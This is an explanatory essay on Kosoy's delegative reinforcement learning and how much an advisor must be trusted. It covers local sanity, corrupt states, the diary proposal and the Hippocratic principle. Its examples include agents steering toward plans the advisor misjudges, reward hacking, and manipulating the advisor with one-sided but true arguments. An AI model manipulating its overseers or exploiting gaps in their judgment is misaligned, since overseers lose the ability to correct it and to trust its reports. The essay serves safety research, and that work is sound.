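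A confused person who supplies the reward can have the same effect as a faulty sensor. Suppose the advisor also scores the agent's results from 0 to 1. In one state, the advisor understands the results and correctly gives them 0.6. In another, the results look impressive and the advisor gives them 1, although they deserve 0.1. An agent that maximises the score prefers the second state. This preference would disappear if the advisor learned to judge the results properly. Better judgment at the two doors, however, would only make the doors more attractive.

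An agent can favor plans its advisor doesn't understand even when the advisor's scores are right on average. Suppose an agent can predict the advisor's scores and picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, all truly worth 0.6. The advisor understands half of the plans well, and the other half are unfamiliar. Its scores average 0.6 in both halves, but the standard deviation is 0.02 for the familiar plans and 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will average about 0.66 among the familiar plans and about 0.90 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent will almost always choose a plan the advisor doesn't understand. The effect gets stronger as the agent compares more plans.

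An agent can bring its advisor into an unfamiliar situation without representing the advisor as mistaken, so doing this need not be deception. Kosoy's October 2017 post calls a state "corrupt" if both the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable there. A designer can tell the agent that such states exist, but without further help the agent cannot know when it is about to enter one. If it then interferes with its own reward channel, one can see this equally well as an act against its designers or as a result of not knowing which states are corrupt. Kosoy favours the second view, in which the advisor can provide the missing information by avoiding those states.

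In the 2019 model the problem can't arise in this form, because all hypotheses share the same fixed reward function of the state. For the version with corrupt states, MIRI describes a guarantee that, under certain assumptions, nobody will tamper with the agent's reward or its advice channel. In particular, the agent's own advisor can't cause it to enter a corrupt state. One assumption is that the advisor, while still reliable, never takes an action that leads to corruption. This assumption removes the incentive only if the agent can learn from the advisor's behaviour which steps to avoid, and an advisor who occasionally takes each step on the way to a misleading result gives the agent no such warning.

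### A related argument about human values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has made a broader argument that doesn't depend on delegation. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are found by searching for inputs the system gets wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems, and argues that even an AI that is trying to help could trigger them.

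An AI might, for instance, give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, so that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. It might offer them options that parts of their motivation can't resist, such as stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. While trying to find out what people like most, it would in effect search for adversarial examples to their values, much as the agent above picked the plans with the largest scoring errors. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Dai grants that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but expects AI to make it much worse by advancing technology faster than people learn to handle it safely.

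Asking for help doesn't obviously solve this. Dai describes an AI that faces choices it can't settle by itself and doesn't know how to ask its user about them without risking corrupting the user. If the AI is very cautious, it may be unable to decide, or may make many poor choices because they seem safe, but with too little caution it may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

The most substantial reply in the discussion was that people have a protection that image classifiers lack, because they can reason explicitly and often know when they do not understand a situation. The respondent expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong outside present conditions, but was less sure that carefully reasoned ones would. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, while the known failures of classifiers occur on images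 very close to their training data.

Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought this check might often be good enough against manipulation by other people, but was unlikely to withstand a much more powerful search for weaknesses. The track record of explicit reasoning is evidence that human judgment does not collapse as soon as conditions change. It is weaker evidence about very rapid change, because people built up that record over many generations, with time to notice and correct mistakes.

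Another participant questioned whether values can be wrong at all, since a person's values are the standard for judging them. This participant would expect to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai answered that some values seem less arbitrary than others, for example those with a deep philosophical justification compared with those that some accident produced in the brain. Dai also revised the original picture slightly, suggesting that people's values apply to their mental models of a situation, so they may be unable to evaluate one that is too alien to model. That would be hardly more useful than a random evaluation to an agent that needs an answer.

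In a further reply, one respondent accepted that people behave badly on some inputs but doubted that the comparison with machine learning helped much in finding solutions. They suggested that an AI could defer to an idealised version of its users, or to people in a safe environment, instead of to its users as they are. In a related exchange, Dai said the advantage of such idealised people was that they could seek out new experiences when they were ready, whereas real people may have to deal with strange situations before then. The other participant was at first sceptical, because someone who judges from a safe distance is also judging a situation unlike their own. They gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it himself. They later withdrew the objection, accepting that idealised people could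 choose to have such experiences too.

Kosoy agreed with Dai that people may make critical errors of judgment in situations they cannot comprehend, and classed such situations as a special case of corrupt states. In Kosoy's account of imperfect rationality, people can have definite values despite this weakness as long as they rarely become corrupt when left alone. Whether someone meets that condition depends on their environment as well as their character, so an agent can make a reliable person unreliable by changing their environment, without interfering with them directly.

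## Is it enough for the advisor to be competent in some states?

A theory could count situations the advisor cannot understand as corrupt states and require nothing of the advisor in them. In the October 2017 post, Kosoy defines a set U of uncorrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are both reliable, and puts no condition on the advisor outside U. An advisor who meets the conditions inside U is locally sane. This is weaker than sanity in every state, but less so than it seems, because U has to contain every state the advisor has any chance of reaching alone, and the advisor has to recognise the boundary of U without fail.

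### Four conditions inside the region

The conditions distinguish actions more finely than the labels "safe" and "optimal" do. Kosoy expands Q(s, a, γ) in powers of 1 − γ and compares the coefficients in order. The safe actions A⁰(s) have the best constant term. A¹(s) contains the safe actions with the best coefficient of 1 − γ, and A²(s) contains the members of A¹(s) with the best coefficient of (1 − γ)². Roughly, an action in A¹(s) loses no reward but may postpone some, and an action in A²(s) doesn't postpone any either.

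Write T(U | s, a) for the probability that the next state lies in U. Under Definition 4 of the post, an advisor with policy υ is locally ε-sane if the starting state lies in U and four conditions hold in every state s of U:

- (i) Staying inside: if υ(a | s) > 0, then T(U | s, a) = 1. Nothing the advisor might do can lead to a corrupt state.
- (ii) Safety: υ(a | s) > 0 only for actions a in A⁰(s). Nothing the advisor might do loses long-run value.
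- (iii) Near-optimality: υ(a | s) > ε for at least one action a in A¹(s).
- (iv) Nothing to gain outside: T(U | s, a) = 1 for at least one action a in A²(s). Someone who wants the best result never needs to risk corruption.

Conditions (ii) and (iii) are the usual 2017 requirements on a sane advisor, restricted to U. Condition (iv) is about the world. The action it refers to has to exist, but the advisor never has to take it.

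Condition (i) determines how small U can be. The agent and the advisor start in U, and none of the advisor's possible actions leads out of it, so U contains every state that the advisor could reach by acting alone, however unlikely. Local sanity therefore exempts only the states that the advisor could never reach alone. If an operator has a one in a billion chance per shift of setting off a chain of events that floods the reactor hall, the flooded hall belongs to U, and the operator has to act safely there.

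### Replacing the corrupt states with a dead end

Kosoy proves the guarantee by turning the new problem into the old one.

1. Keep the states in U and merge all the others into a single dead end, which pays 0 in every round and which no action can leave. Call the result the reduced world.
2. Compare the two worlds. By condition (iv), some policy that never leaves U falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times (1 − γ)². For every state in U, the constant term of the value and the coefficient of 1 − γ are therefore the same in both worlds.
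3. Check the advisor. Because these terms agree and the advisor never steps into the dead end, the actions that were safe or near-optimal in the original world are still so in the reduced one. In the dead end itself every action is equally worthless, so whatever the advisor does there counts as safe and optimal. The advisor is now sane in the ordinary sense, in every state.
4. Apply the main theorem to the reduced world. It gives an agent whose regret there is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4).
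5. Return to the original world. Rewards are never negative, so the agent earns at least as much there as in the reduced world, and the best possible value is higher by at most a constant times 1 − γ.

The last correction hardly matters. If γ = 0.9999 and we ignore constants, the main term is 0.1 and the correction is 0.0001. The agent therefore learns at the same rate from a locally sane advisor as from one who is sane everywhere.

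The algorithm changes just as little. In a later discussion, Kosoy called the modification rather trivial: the algorithm replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with an inescapable state of zero reward, then runs as usual. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so an agent that plans with it has no reason to enter the corrupt states. It isn't an estimate of what those states are worth.

### What the agent has to know about the boundary

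Corollary 2 states the result for a list of N hypotheses. Hypothesis k now consists of a world, an advisor who is locally ε-sane in it, a set Uᵏ of uncorrupt states and a reward function rᵏ. The reward function may differ between hypotheses, which the main theorem doesn't allow. But if the same history of actions and observations is possible under hypotheses j and k, and leads to an uncorrupt state under both, then rʲ and rᵏ must assign it the same reward. If this holds for every pair, there is a single policy whose regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4) under each hypothesis.

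*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* interprets the extra condition to mean that the reward is observable in uncorrupt states. Suppose a display shows a reward of 0.9. The true reward must be 0.9 under every hypothesis in which the display works, but it can have any value under a hypothesis in which someone has tampered with the display.

Without this condition, the agent might never find out what it should pursue. For example, suppose a machine has two levers and the agent never sees the rewards. Under one hypothesis, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. The advisor pulls each lever half the time under both hypotheses, which is sane because no pull does lasting damage. The agent therefore can't tell which hypothesis is true. If it pulls the left lever in a share p of rounds, its average regret per round is 1 − p under the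 first hypothesis and p under the second, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however long it plays.

The agent can learn where the boundary lies by watching what the advisor refuses to do. Take the path to the two doors from the previous section, and suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely:

- Under "closed", the doors are corrupt and nothing behind them has any value. The advisor sometimes takes the first two steps but always turns back before the third.
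- Under "open", the left door is good and the advisor knows it. The advisor takes the third step with probability 0.05, like the other two.

When the agent draws "open", it walks two steps by itself and then delegates, because the advisor would never take the third step under "closed". The advisor turns back, which is weak evidence against "open", since an advisor under "open" would also turn back 95% of the time. The advisor has to turn back 90 times before the agent's belief in "open" falls below 1%.

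All 90 requests bring the advisor to the edge, and condition (i) doesn't allow the advisor to take the third step by mistake even once, so the advisor has to be extremely reliable there. An advisor who makes that mistake once in 100 times has about a 60% chance of making it at least once in 90 requests.

The list of hypotheses must also include the right boundary. Suppose the designer left out "closed", and under every remaining hypothesis the advisor takes the third step 5% of the time. The real advisor is always locally sane and would refuse the step every time. But the step passes the agent's test under every hypothesis on the list, so the agent has no reason to delegate, and the advisor's caution can't stop it from taking the step.

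### The two doors again

In the original example, the advisor takes the third step with probability 0.05. If the doors count as corrupt, this breaks condition (i). Drawing the boundary elsewhere doesn't help, because U has to include everything the advisor can reach. It therefore has to include the doors, and the advisor's guess between them then breaks condition (ii).

Suppose instead that the advisor never takes the third step, and that one of the agent's hypotheses describes this correctly. In the reduced world, home and the two states on the way each give a reward of 0.6, and the third step leads to a dead end. An agent that has identified this world stays at home or moves along the safe part of the path. It gets 0.6 in every round, which is better than the 0.5 it could expect from going to the doors and relying on a guess.

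It also gives up any chance of earning 1. If the good room really yields 1, the best policy goes there and the agent's regret is 0.4, which doesn't shrink with a longer horizon. This doesn't contradict Corollary 2, because conditions (iii) and (iv) both fail in the last state before the doors, where the only near-optimal choice is to go on, which leads out of U. Because the advisor is sane in the reduced world, the reduction still gives the weaker guarantee that the agent's regret compared with 0.6 goes to zero. The full result assumes that the agent can get as much value inside U as outside it.

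The agent would stay at home even if the left door were the good one under every hypothesis, as long as the doors were also corrupt under every hypothesis. The replacement removes everything behind the doors from the agent's plans, including what the agent knows about it. If home were worth only 0.4, the agent would still stay there, although guessing between the doors would be worth 0.5.

An advisor who refuses only the third step also needs good judgment in a state they rarely reach. Working alone, with a 5% chance of taking each step, they would need about 420 rounds on average to reach the last state before the doors, while the agent gets there in two. So even the local assumption relies on the advisor's judgment in unfamiliar states along the edge of U, where they have to recognise that the next step goes too far.

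A designer could try to avoid this by drawing the boundary close to home, where the advisor has plenty of experience. But condition (i) then requires an advisor who never takes even the first step away. A real person with ordinary habits probably wouldn't meet that condition, and an agent that learned from an advisor who did would have very little room to improve on them.

### An advisor who already avoids every catastrophe

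Directly after the definition, Kosoy writes that the requirement "is still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe. That makes the theory unsuitable for modelling an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes, which Kosoy describes as the ultimate interest of the work.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes this requirement while a danger lasts, and gives an example of what the advisor must still do. A plan is a string of n binary digits, and exactly one plan averts the disaster. The advisor composes plans by adding and deleting digits at random. It carries out a complete plan with probability ε if the plan is right, and almost never if it is wrong. Carrying out a wrong plan would cause the disaster immediately.

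With n = 30 there are about a billion plans. In the version Kosoy analyses, the risk of disaster in each round is n^(−5), or about one in 24 million. Someone who knew the right plan would need about 30 rounds and run a total risk of roughly one in 800,000. The advisor alone would search for roughly a billion rounds, so disaster would almost certainly come first. An agent with a short list of candidate plans can compose each one and let the advisor judge it. The agent's risk of disaster shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) as n grows. That bound falls slowly (ignoring constants, it is still 0.43 at n = 30), but the advisor's own risk approaches certainty.

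The agent searches for plans here, and the advisor only has to recognise a good one. Kosoy notes that the example can be read as a version of an approval-directed agent, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for a system that does what its overseer would approve of. Recognising a good plan is a much more plausible demand on a real advisor than finding one alone. But it still requires almost perfect judgment of complete plans that the advisor would practically never have come across, and the agent chooses which of them the advisor sees.

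### Is it safe only because the agent never goes there?

In June 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Kosoy's work in a newsletter, questioned how much this approach achieves. He was concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a high measured reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A DRL agent maximises a given reward function and can't learn that it should maximise a different one. Shah accepted that the agent would stay out of any area the advisor never explores. But if safety required never exploring anywhere that reward hacking could occur, that didn't feel like much progress to him.

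Kosoy agreed with the description but disputed that it was a fault. The algorithm does deal with corruption by keeping the agent out of corrupt states, though a small risk remains that the agent discards the true hypothesis and enters one anyway. Kosoy asked Shah whether an agent should explore a corrupt state in which something has scrambled a human's brain so that they give high rewards.

Shah agreed that it shouldn't, and said the same of any state that would cause an existential catastrophe. He then restated his objection, which is the problem of the missing "closed" hypothesis. The method works only if the agent starts with the right hypotheses, he said, and finding those seemed to him the main difficulty.

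Kosoy replied that any generally capable AI needs a very rich set of hypotheses, something like a universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones. Kosoy argued that a system powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of the world, including the people in it, so modelling its advisor as well shouldn't be much harder. Shah was not convinced, because he expected a real system's prior to contain many more hypotheses that lead to capable behaviour than ones that lead to behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior, or an implicit one that looks anything like the universal prior. Kosoy considered the distinction between explicit and implicit priors unimportant, because the theory is about formal properties that an algorithm can have whether or not anyone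 wrote its prior down.

Kosoy's answer about the scrambled brain is convincing in that case, because nobody loses anything by avoiding such a state. But in the case of the two doors, nobody has tampered with the advisor or the rewards, and the advisor merely lacks information that someone could perhaps obtain. The definition treats both cases alike because it depends only on whether the advisor is reliable. How much the approach gives up therefore depends on what the excluded region contains. The loss is small if the region is mostly manipulation and disaster, but if it is mostly new medicines, unfamiliar machines and other things that no advisor has yet learned to judge, the agent is safe but loses much of its usefulness.

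The reply about rich priors is also incomplete. A good model of people might predict that an advisor will occasionally cross the boundary by mistake, but Corollary 2, like the main theorem, does not allow any hypothesis in which the advisor is fallible.

### When competence fades gradually

Kosoy suggested that Shah might also be uneasy because real corruption comes in degrees, and a real advisor avoids most of it but not all. Kosoy conceded that the model is extremely simplified in this respect, and pointed to a treatment of partial corruption in delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), where the agent can't see the reward and the advisor has to favour the best action.

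*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* assigns each action a number L, which one can read as the loss the advisor appears to expect from that action. The advisor takes the action e^(−βL) times as often as their most likely one, where β again measures how rational they are. In the simplest case, L is at least the true loss V − Q at every step. The new definition requires only that, under any policy, the expected discounted sum of L is at least the expected discounted sum of true losses, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows.

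An advisor may therefore underestimate losses in some states if they were reluctant enough to go there. Suppose that beyond some boundary the advisor underestimates the loss from each action by up to d. Before crossing, the advisor has to have overestimated losses by a discounted total of at least

d·γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ),

where m is the last round before the crossing. If the crossing comes early, this is about d times the horizon.

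If β = 100 and the horizon is 1,000 rounds, one round's reward is at most 0.001 of the total reward. If the advisor's judgment beyond the boundary is off by a tenth of that per round, then d = 0.0001 and the required total is about 0.1. The advisor may then take a step across the boundary at most e^(−10) times as often as the best action, or about once for every 22,000 times they take the best action. If their judgment is off by a whole round's reward, the required total is about 1, and the ratio falls to e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The required total never needs to exceed 1, because mistakes cannot lose more than the total reward.

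The advisor's reluctance can be spread over several steps. If three steps lead to the boundary, it is enough for the advisor to take each of them about 1/28 as often as the best action, because 28³ is roughly 22,000. This fits a person who grows more uneasy along the way better than a rule that allows every step except the last. The hard boundary is the special case in which L is infinite for some step on the way, so the advisor never takes that step.

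This version also shows how much a broken assumption weakens the guarantee. In the proof in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, any shortfall between the two totals is added to the bound on average regret, so an advisor whose reluctance falls short by 0.05 raises the bound by 0.05. Corollary 2, by contrast, does not apply if the advisor violates local sanity even once.

But the improvement applies in a setting that requires more of the advisor elsewhere, since β still has to grow with the horizon. It also assumes that reluctance and incompetence go together. The operator with the rerouted pipes feels no reluctance, because they have no sign that they have crossed a boundary.

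The table compares the assumption of sanity in every state, which Kosoy uses in the 2019 paper, with the local version for DRL.

| | Sane in every state | Locally sane |
|---|---|---|
| Where the advisor must be competent | In every state that any sequence of actions can reach | In every uncorrupt state, including all states the advisor could reach alone |
| Who must recognise the boundary | Nobody, because there is none | The advisor, who must never risk crossing it, and the agent, which needs a hypothesis that places it correctly |
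| What the agent gives up | Nothing in the long run | Anything of value beyond the boundary, such as the extra 0.4 behind the good door; condition (iv) assumes there is nothing |
| What happens if the assumption is false | The guarantee lapses, and the agent may delegate a fatal choice to an advisor who guesses | The guarantee lapses, and the agent may cross the boundary without asking, or the advisor may cross it when asked |

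## Would a cautious advisor keep the agent within what the advisor understands?

Sanity in every state and local sanity both require the advisor to be right about places the advisor has rarely or never seen. In discussions of the theory, Kosoy has defended delegation on a weaker assumption, that sensible people don't carry out strange and complicated plans they don't understand. Suppose the advisor would never start such a plan. If even one of the agent's surviving hypotheses reflects this, the plan fails the agent's test and the agent won't start it by itself. If the agent delegates, the advisor won't start it either.

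An advisor who knows nothing about nuclear reactors can meet this expectation, because they only have to notice their ignorance and leave the reactor alone. Kosoy gave this answer to Taylor's reactor objection. In 2019, Shah raised a harder case, in which an agent has learned that it is rewarded for making paperclips and has built a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips without further help. Shah called this kind of failure a "nearest unblocked strategy". If a safeguard rules out one harmful plan, an optimiser may settle on the most similar plan that the safeguard misses.

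Kosoy replied, much as before, that the advisor wouldn't do something so odd without understanding it, so the agent can't either. Shah also asked whether this approach is any safer than having a human review every action, or only reduces how much the human has to review. Kosoy said that for the existing theory it more or less only reduces the reviewing, provided the reviewer is rather conservative. The agent delegates in a smaller share of its rounds as the horizon grows, so it does need less review. But the review provides no protection if the reviewer would have approved the nanorobot.

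Kosoy relies on the advisor in a similar way when the danger lies in the agent's own beliefs. One of the agent's hypotheses might contain a model of a hostile planner. This hypothesis could predict correctly for a long time, then make a false prediction at a crucial moment that leads the agent into an irreversible mistake. The other hypotheses disagree with it at that moment, so the agent delegates to the advisor, whose action exposes the bad hypothesis. This works if the advisor knows what to do at that moment, but a planner that could choose the moment would choose one when the advisor doesn't know what to do.

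### Writing down the reasons first

An agent limited to plans that the advisor can work out in their head would be safe but not very useful. The diary that Kosoy proposed for handovers is also meant to lift this limit, because the advisor can act on a complicated plan after writing down the reasons for it, and never before. The diary counts as part of the world, so a state becomes a pair (w, d), where d is the text written so far and w is everything else. One can then follow the idea through the DRL algorithm:

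1. Writing an entry is an ordinary action that changes d and leaves w alone.
2. For a complicated action b, υ(b | w, d) is zero unless d contains an explanation that the advisor understands and finds convincing.
3. As long as one surviving hypothesis includes this rule, b fails the agent's test when the explanation is missing.
4. An agent that wants to take b therefore has to write the explanation first. Each entry has to pass the same test, so it must be something the advisor might have written.

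The last step gives some protection against manipulation. The agent can't persuade the advisor with mathematics they never learned, or with a string of words that happens to confuse them, because the advisor would never write such things themselves. Kosoy describes the result as an agent that does what the advisor would do on their best day.

The diary works well for handovers in the middle of a plan. In the factoring example, if the advisor always writes the primes down before announcing their product, an agent that imitates the advisor will too, and whoever takes over can read the answer. A chess player could likewise write down what a knight sacrifice is meant to achieve.

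The diary also helps with some changes to the surroundings. If the operator reads in it that the pipes have moved and that valve 4 is now the safe one, the states before and after the rerouting no longer look the same. This works only if the advisor would never reroute pipes without recording it and would read the entry while the pressure is rising.

The time spent writing an explanation matters less the further ahead the agent plans. An explanation of 2,000 characters, written at one character per round, takes up 0.2% of a horizon of a million rounds. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 rounds, and the same explanation would take 20 times as long.

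Kosoy also considered building the rules for using the diary into the agent's initial beliefs, along with the assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world. The diary is meant to affect the advisor, but the agent would assume that an entry changes the world only through what somebody does after reading it.

Taylor thought that having the agent write out its reactor plan was essentially transparency, meaning that humans can inspect how an AI makes its decisions. Kosoy accepted the description but argued that this transparency is easier to get because it requires no separate technique and follows from DRL and an advisor who keeps a diary.

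That is an advantage for the designer, but the diary provides less than people usually expect from transparency. The agent writes reasons that the advisor could have given and would accept. It chooses the plan by a calculation over its hypotheses, and the scheme doesn't require the written reasons to match that calculation.

### True arguments, chosen selectively

Kosoy concedes that the diary isn't a sufficient defence against manipulation, because the agent can write down every argument the advisor could have thought of in favour of a plan and leave out every argument against it.

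Suppose a fair assessment of a plan would list 10 points in its favour and 30 against. An advisor who thinks of these points in random order has about a one in 850 million chance of writing all ten favourable points before any objection. An agent can write those ten points as its first ten entries, and each passes its test. The advisor would start with a favourable point 25% of the time and, after nine of them, would write the tenth next about 3% of the time. Every entry is true and easy to understand. An agent that believes the plan is best has no reason to write the objections, which take up rounds and might change the advisor's mind.

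This is like the walk to the two doors, except that the rare steps are now sentences. The advisor ends up with a list of ten good reasons and no objections, which they would almost never have produced by themselves. They might be suspicious, or they might read the list as they would their own notes, where a lack of objections usually means they looked for some and found none.

Kosoy hoped to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Shah thought this seemed like a good direction. In the example, an opponent could supply the 30 missing objections, but the advisor would still have to weigh all 40 points in a field they may not know.

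Selective argument also makes Shah's nanorobot harder to stop. An entry could truthfully explain that the machine turns scrap metal into paperclips and needs no staff, which sounds harmless, but leave out that it makes copies of itself. An advisor who was baffled by the machine would refuse to continue, but this advisor thinks they understand it. Kosoy's argument covers only plans that people know they don't understand, and this machine was dangerous because the advisor didn't know it copied itself.

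The diary helps little with the other two ways of reaching an unfamiliar situation. At the two doors, the agent has no complicated plan to explain, and nobody can write down which door is good because nobody knows. At best, an advisor who planned the whole walk on paper might notice that the walk ends in a guess. When the advisor's mistakes raise the agent's reward, the diary may make things worse, because the agent can search for misleading explanations as well as misleading results.

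There is no proof that the diary works. The 2019 theorem formally covers it, because the diary is part of the state, but a sane advisor by definition acts safely whatever the diary contains, even a one-sided list. It is still unknown whether a person with a diary comes close to being such an advisor. Kosoy hoped to analyze the idea formally, but the research directions Kosoy published in 2023 don't include it.

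### Sane by the advisor's own beliefs

Kosoy has another way to ask less of the advisor, which is to judge their sanity by what they believe about the world. A trap is then an action that loses long-run value according to those beliefs. If the advisor gives world i the probability wᵢ, the value of a policy π by their beliefs is

V_B(π) = Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π) is its value if world i is the real one. The guarantee changes accordingly, and says that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy admits that this is worth less than doing well in the real world. But from the advisor's point of view, building such an agent is the best available strategy. The 2019 theorem doesn't provide this guarantee, because a person who is unsure which world they live in doesn't fit easily into an ordinary Markov decision process. Kosoy expected a model with partly hidden states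 to allow it, and had already taken this view in an earlier essay on a different setting.

This reading handles the original two-door example well. The advisor knows they would be guessing, so by their own beliefs the doors are worth 0.5 and staying at home is worth 0.6. Someone who acts on those beliefs turns back before the doors, and the best agent by the same beliefs also stays at home. This works even if nobody knows which door is good, as long as the advisor is aware of their own ignorance.

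Suppose the advisor is 95% sure that the good door is on the left, but it is on the right. Walking to the doors and going left is worth 0.95 by the advisor's beliefs, so an advisor who does this is sane and an agent that does it is optimal. The guarantee holds even though both lose everything.

The guarantee implies little about the real world. Let r be the agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy in each world, weighted by the advisor's beliefs. If the advisor gives the real world probability w, the shortfall there can be as large as r/w. Here r is 0.05, because the agent loses everything in a world that the advisor considers 5% likely. Since w is also 0.05, r/w is 1, the largest possible loss. The bound is weakest when the advisor is confidently wrong, because w is then very small.

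Kosoy kept this standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme. The overview calls an AI aligned when it approximately maximises what its user values, in expectation according to the user's beliefs. Kosoy considers the objection that people should want an AI with more accurate beliefs than their own, and replies that an AI that starts from the user's beliefs and sees more evidence will make better decisions than the user would.

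That answer covers part of the problem. When the agent has rerouted the pipes without the operator knowing, it has information that would lead the operator, using their own understanding of plumbing, to choose valve 4. The agent opens valve 4 if it acts alone, but if it delegates without mentioning the rerouting, the operator still opens valve 3. Extra evidence also can't help when the belief itself is wrong and the only test is irreversible, as it is at the doors.

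### No worse than leaving the advisor alone

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed what is now called the Hippocratic principle. In expectation, by the user's own beliefs, an AI should leave things no worse than if the user had handled them alone. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the principle, and an algorithm meant to satisfy it, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021). The algorithm is called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, and the user also acts as the advisor:

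1. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates, as in DRL.
2. The advisor regularly forecasts when their task will succeed or fail if they get no more help. For the next hour, they might give a 0.01% chance of success, a 0.01% chance of failure and a 99.98% chance of still working on it.
3. The agent learns what the advisor tends to do, and which of their actions they later turn out to be pleased with, judging by how their forecasts change.
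4. To take over for an hour, the agent draws a few courses of action at random from what it thinks the advisor might do. It carries out the one it expects to leave the advisor most hopeful.

The agent draws courses of action at random because this advisor may sometimes risk a trap. Byrnes gives the example of an advisor who plays a round of Russian roulette and survives. A DRL agent that saw this might conclude that it can play as often as it likes. Suppose instead that the advisor accurately puts the chance of failure in the next hour at 1%. If the agent draws five courses of action and picks one, its risk is at most about 5%, even if it mistakes a fatal course for the best one whenever it draws one.

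The agent takes over only if the benefit outweighs the added risk. For example, if the advisor alone has a 50% chance of finishing the task, the agent has to raise this to about 53% in the 95% of cases where nothing goes wrong.

All of this depends on the advisor's forecasts. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the scheme still needs people with certain good qualities, such as well-calibrated estimates of success. (Someone is well calibrated if things they call 1% likely happen about 1% of the time.) If the advisor reports a risk of 1% and the true risk is 20%, five independent draws can raise the danger to 67%, while the agent still believes it is at most 5%. The advisor alone would have faced a risk of 20%, so the agent has made things much worse without violating the principle, which is based on what the advisor believes.

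An advisor with a good overall record can still underestimate the risk in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an advisor always reports a 1% risk of failure. That is correct for the 99 in 100 working hours that are familiar, but the risk in the remaining hour is 20%. The overall failure rate is 1.19%, so the advisor looks well calibrated. The error shows up only if somebody examines the unfamiliar hours separately, or if an agent makes them more common.

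The same reader summarised Kosoy's approach as assuming that people have many convenient properties and then removing those assumptions one at a time. Kosoy called this "pretty accurate". In Kosoy's ranking, delegative inverse reinforcement learning requires the most of the advisor, DRL less, and the timeline method the least. That ranking is fair, but each step also changes what the advisor has to be good at. The timeline method allows occasional fatal mistakes but requires accurate forecasts, and people have little to base a forecast on in a situation they have never seen.

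Byrnes also observes that Kosoy's agents imitate what people do, not how they come to understand the world. An agent can take an action the advisor might well have taken, but for reasons the advisor would never have thought of. Limiting the agent to actions the advisor might take therefore doesn't limit it to what the advisor understands, which is the problem the diary was meant to solve.

### What Kosoy has kept of delegation

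Delegation to an advisor isn't among the 18 research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, though traps are still among the agenda's central problems. The direction closest to delegation is Expanding Safety Envelope, which assumes that the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. Trying those actions may reveal further safe ones, and so on. The agent has to do about as well as the best policy that uses only actions it can discover this way.

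In the two-door example, such an agent could walk back and forth below the doors forever without learning which one is good. Its target would therefore be 0.6, and it would stay at home and never ask anyone to choose a door. But somebody has to supply the first safe actions, and Kosoy notes that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can discover new safe actions only approximately.

The overview mentions the Hippocratic principle once, as a weak form of corrigibility that might be feasible. Corrigibility roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and Kosoy is fairly pessimistic about approaches built on it. Kosoy prefers Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI works out what its user values and pursues those values more effectively than the user could. The AI would infer the values only from what the user was like before it began to influence them, which removes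 the incentive to change the user. This would avoid asking people for judgments in situations the AI has created. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal, and it depends on mathematics that nobody has worked out yet.

Kosoy considers it an advantage that this AI would not be limited to plans that humans understand. In the argument about the cautious advisor, the agent was safe because it could do only what the advisor understood. In April 2024, Kosoy wrote in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that aligning a full superintelligence in this way is probably easier than aligning a deliberately restricted one.

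The same post outlines promises that a project with an aligned superintelligence could make to the public. One is to use superhuman persuasion only for valid conclusions, with valid arguments, and never against the interests of the person being persuaded. A one-sided list of true points could count as valid argument, so the promise depends on the other two conditions. Both require an AI that already has the right goals, but the diary was meant to work with an agent that simply maximised its reward.

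## Does it help to keep the agent close to what the advisor would do alone?

A DRL agent may take any action the advisor might take, however rarely the advisor takes it. In the two-door example, the advisor goes on with probability 0.05 in each round, while the agent goes on with certainty. This makes each step 20 times as likely, and the direct walk of three steps 20³ = 8,000 times as likely. A designer could limit this factor instead of requiring only that the advisor's probability be above zero. The agent could then still do unusual things, but at most a set number of times as often as the advisor would.

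### Limiting a whole course of events

Let h be a course of events, meaning the states and actions of n rounds in order. Let π be the policy of the agent and advisor together, including the rounds in which the agent delegates, and let υ be the policy of the advisor working alone. The world's transition probabilities T are the same in both cases, so they cancel when we compare how likely h is:

P_π(h) / P_υ(h) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / υ(a₁ | s₁)] · … · [π(aₙ | sₙ) / υ(aₙ | sₙ)].

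Suppose this ratio is at most r for every h. An event B, such as reaching the doors, is a set of courses of events. Adding up their probabilities gives

P_π(B) ≤ r · P_υ(B).

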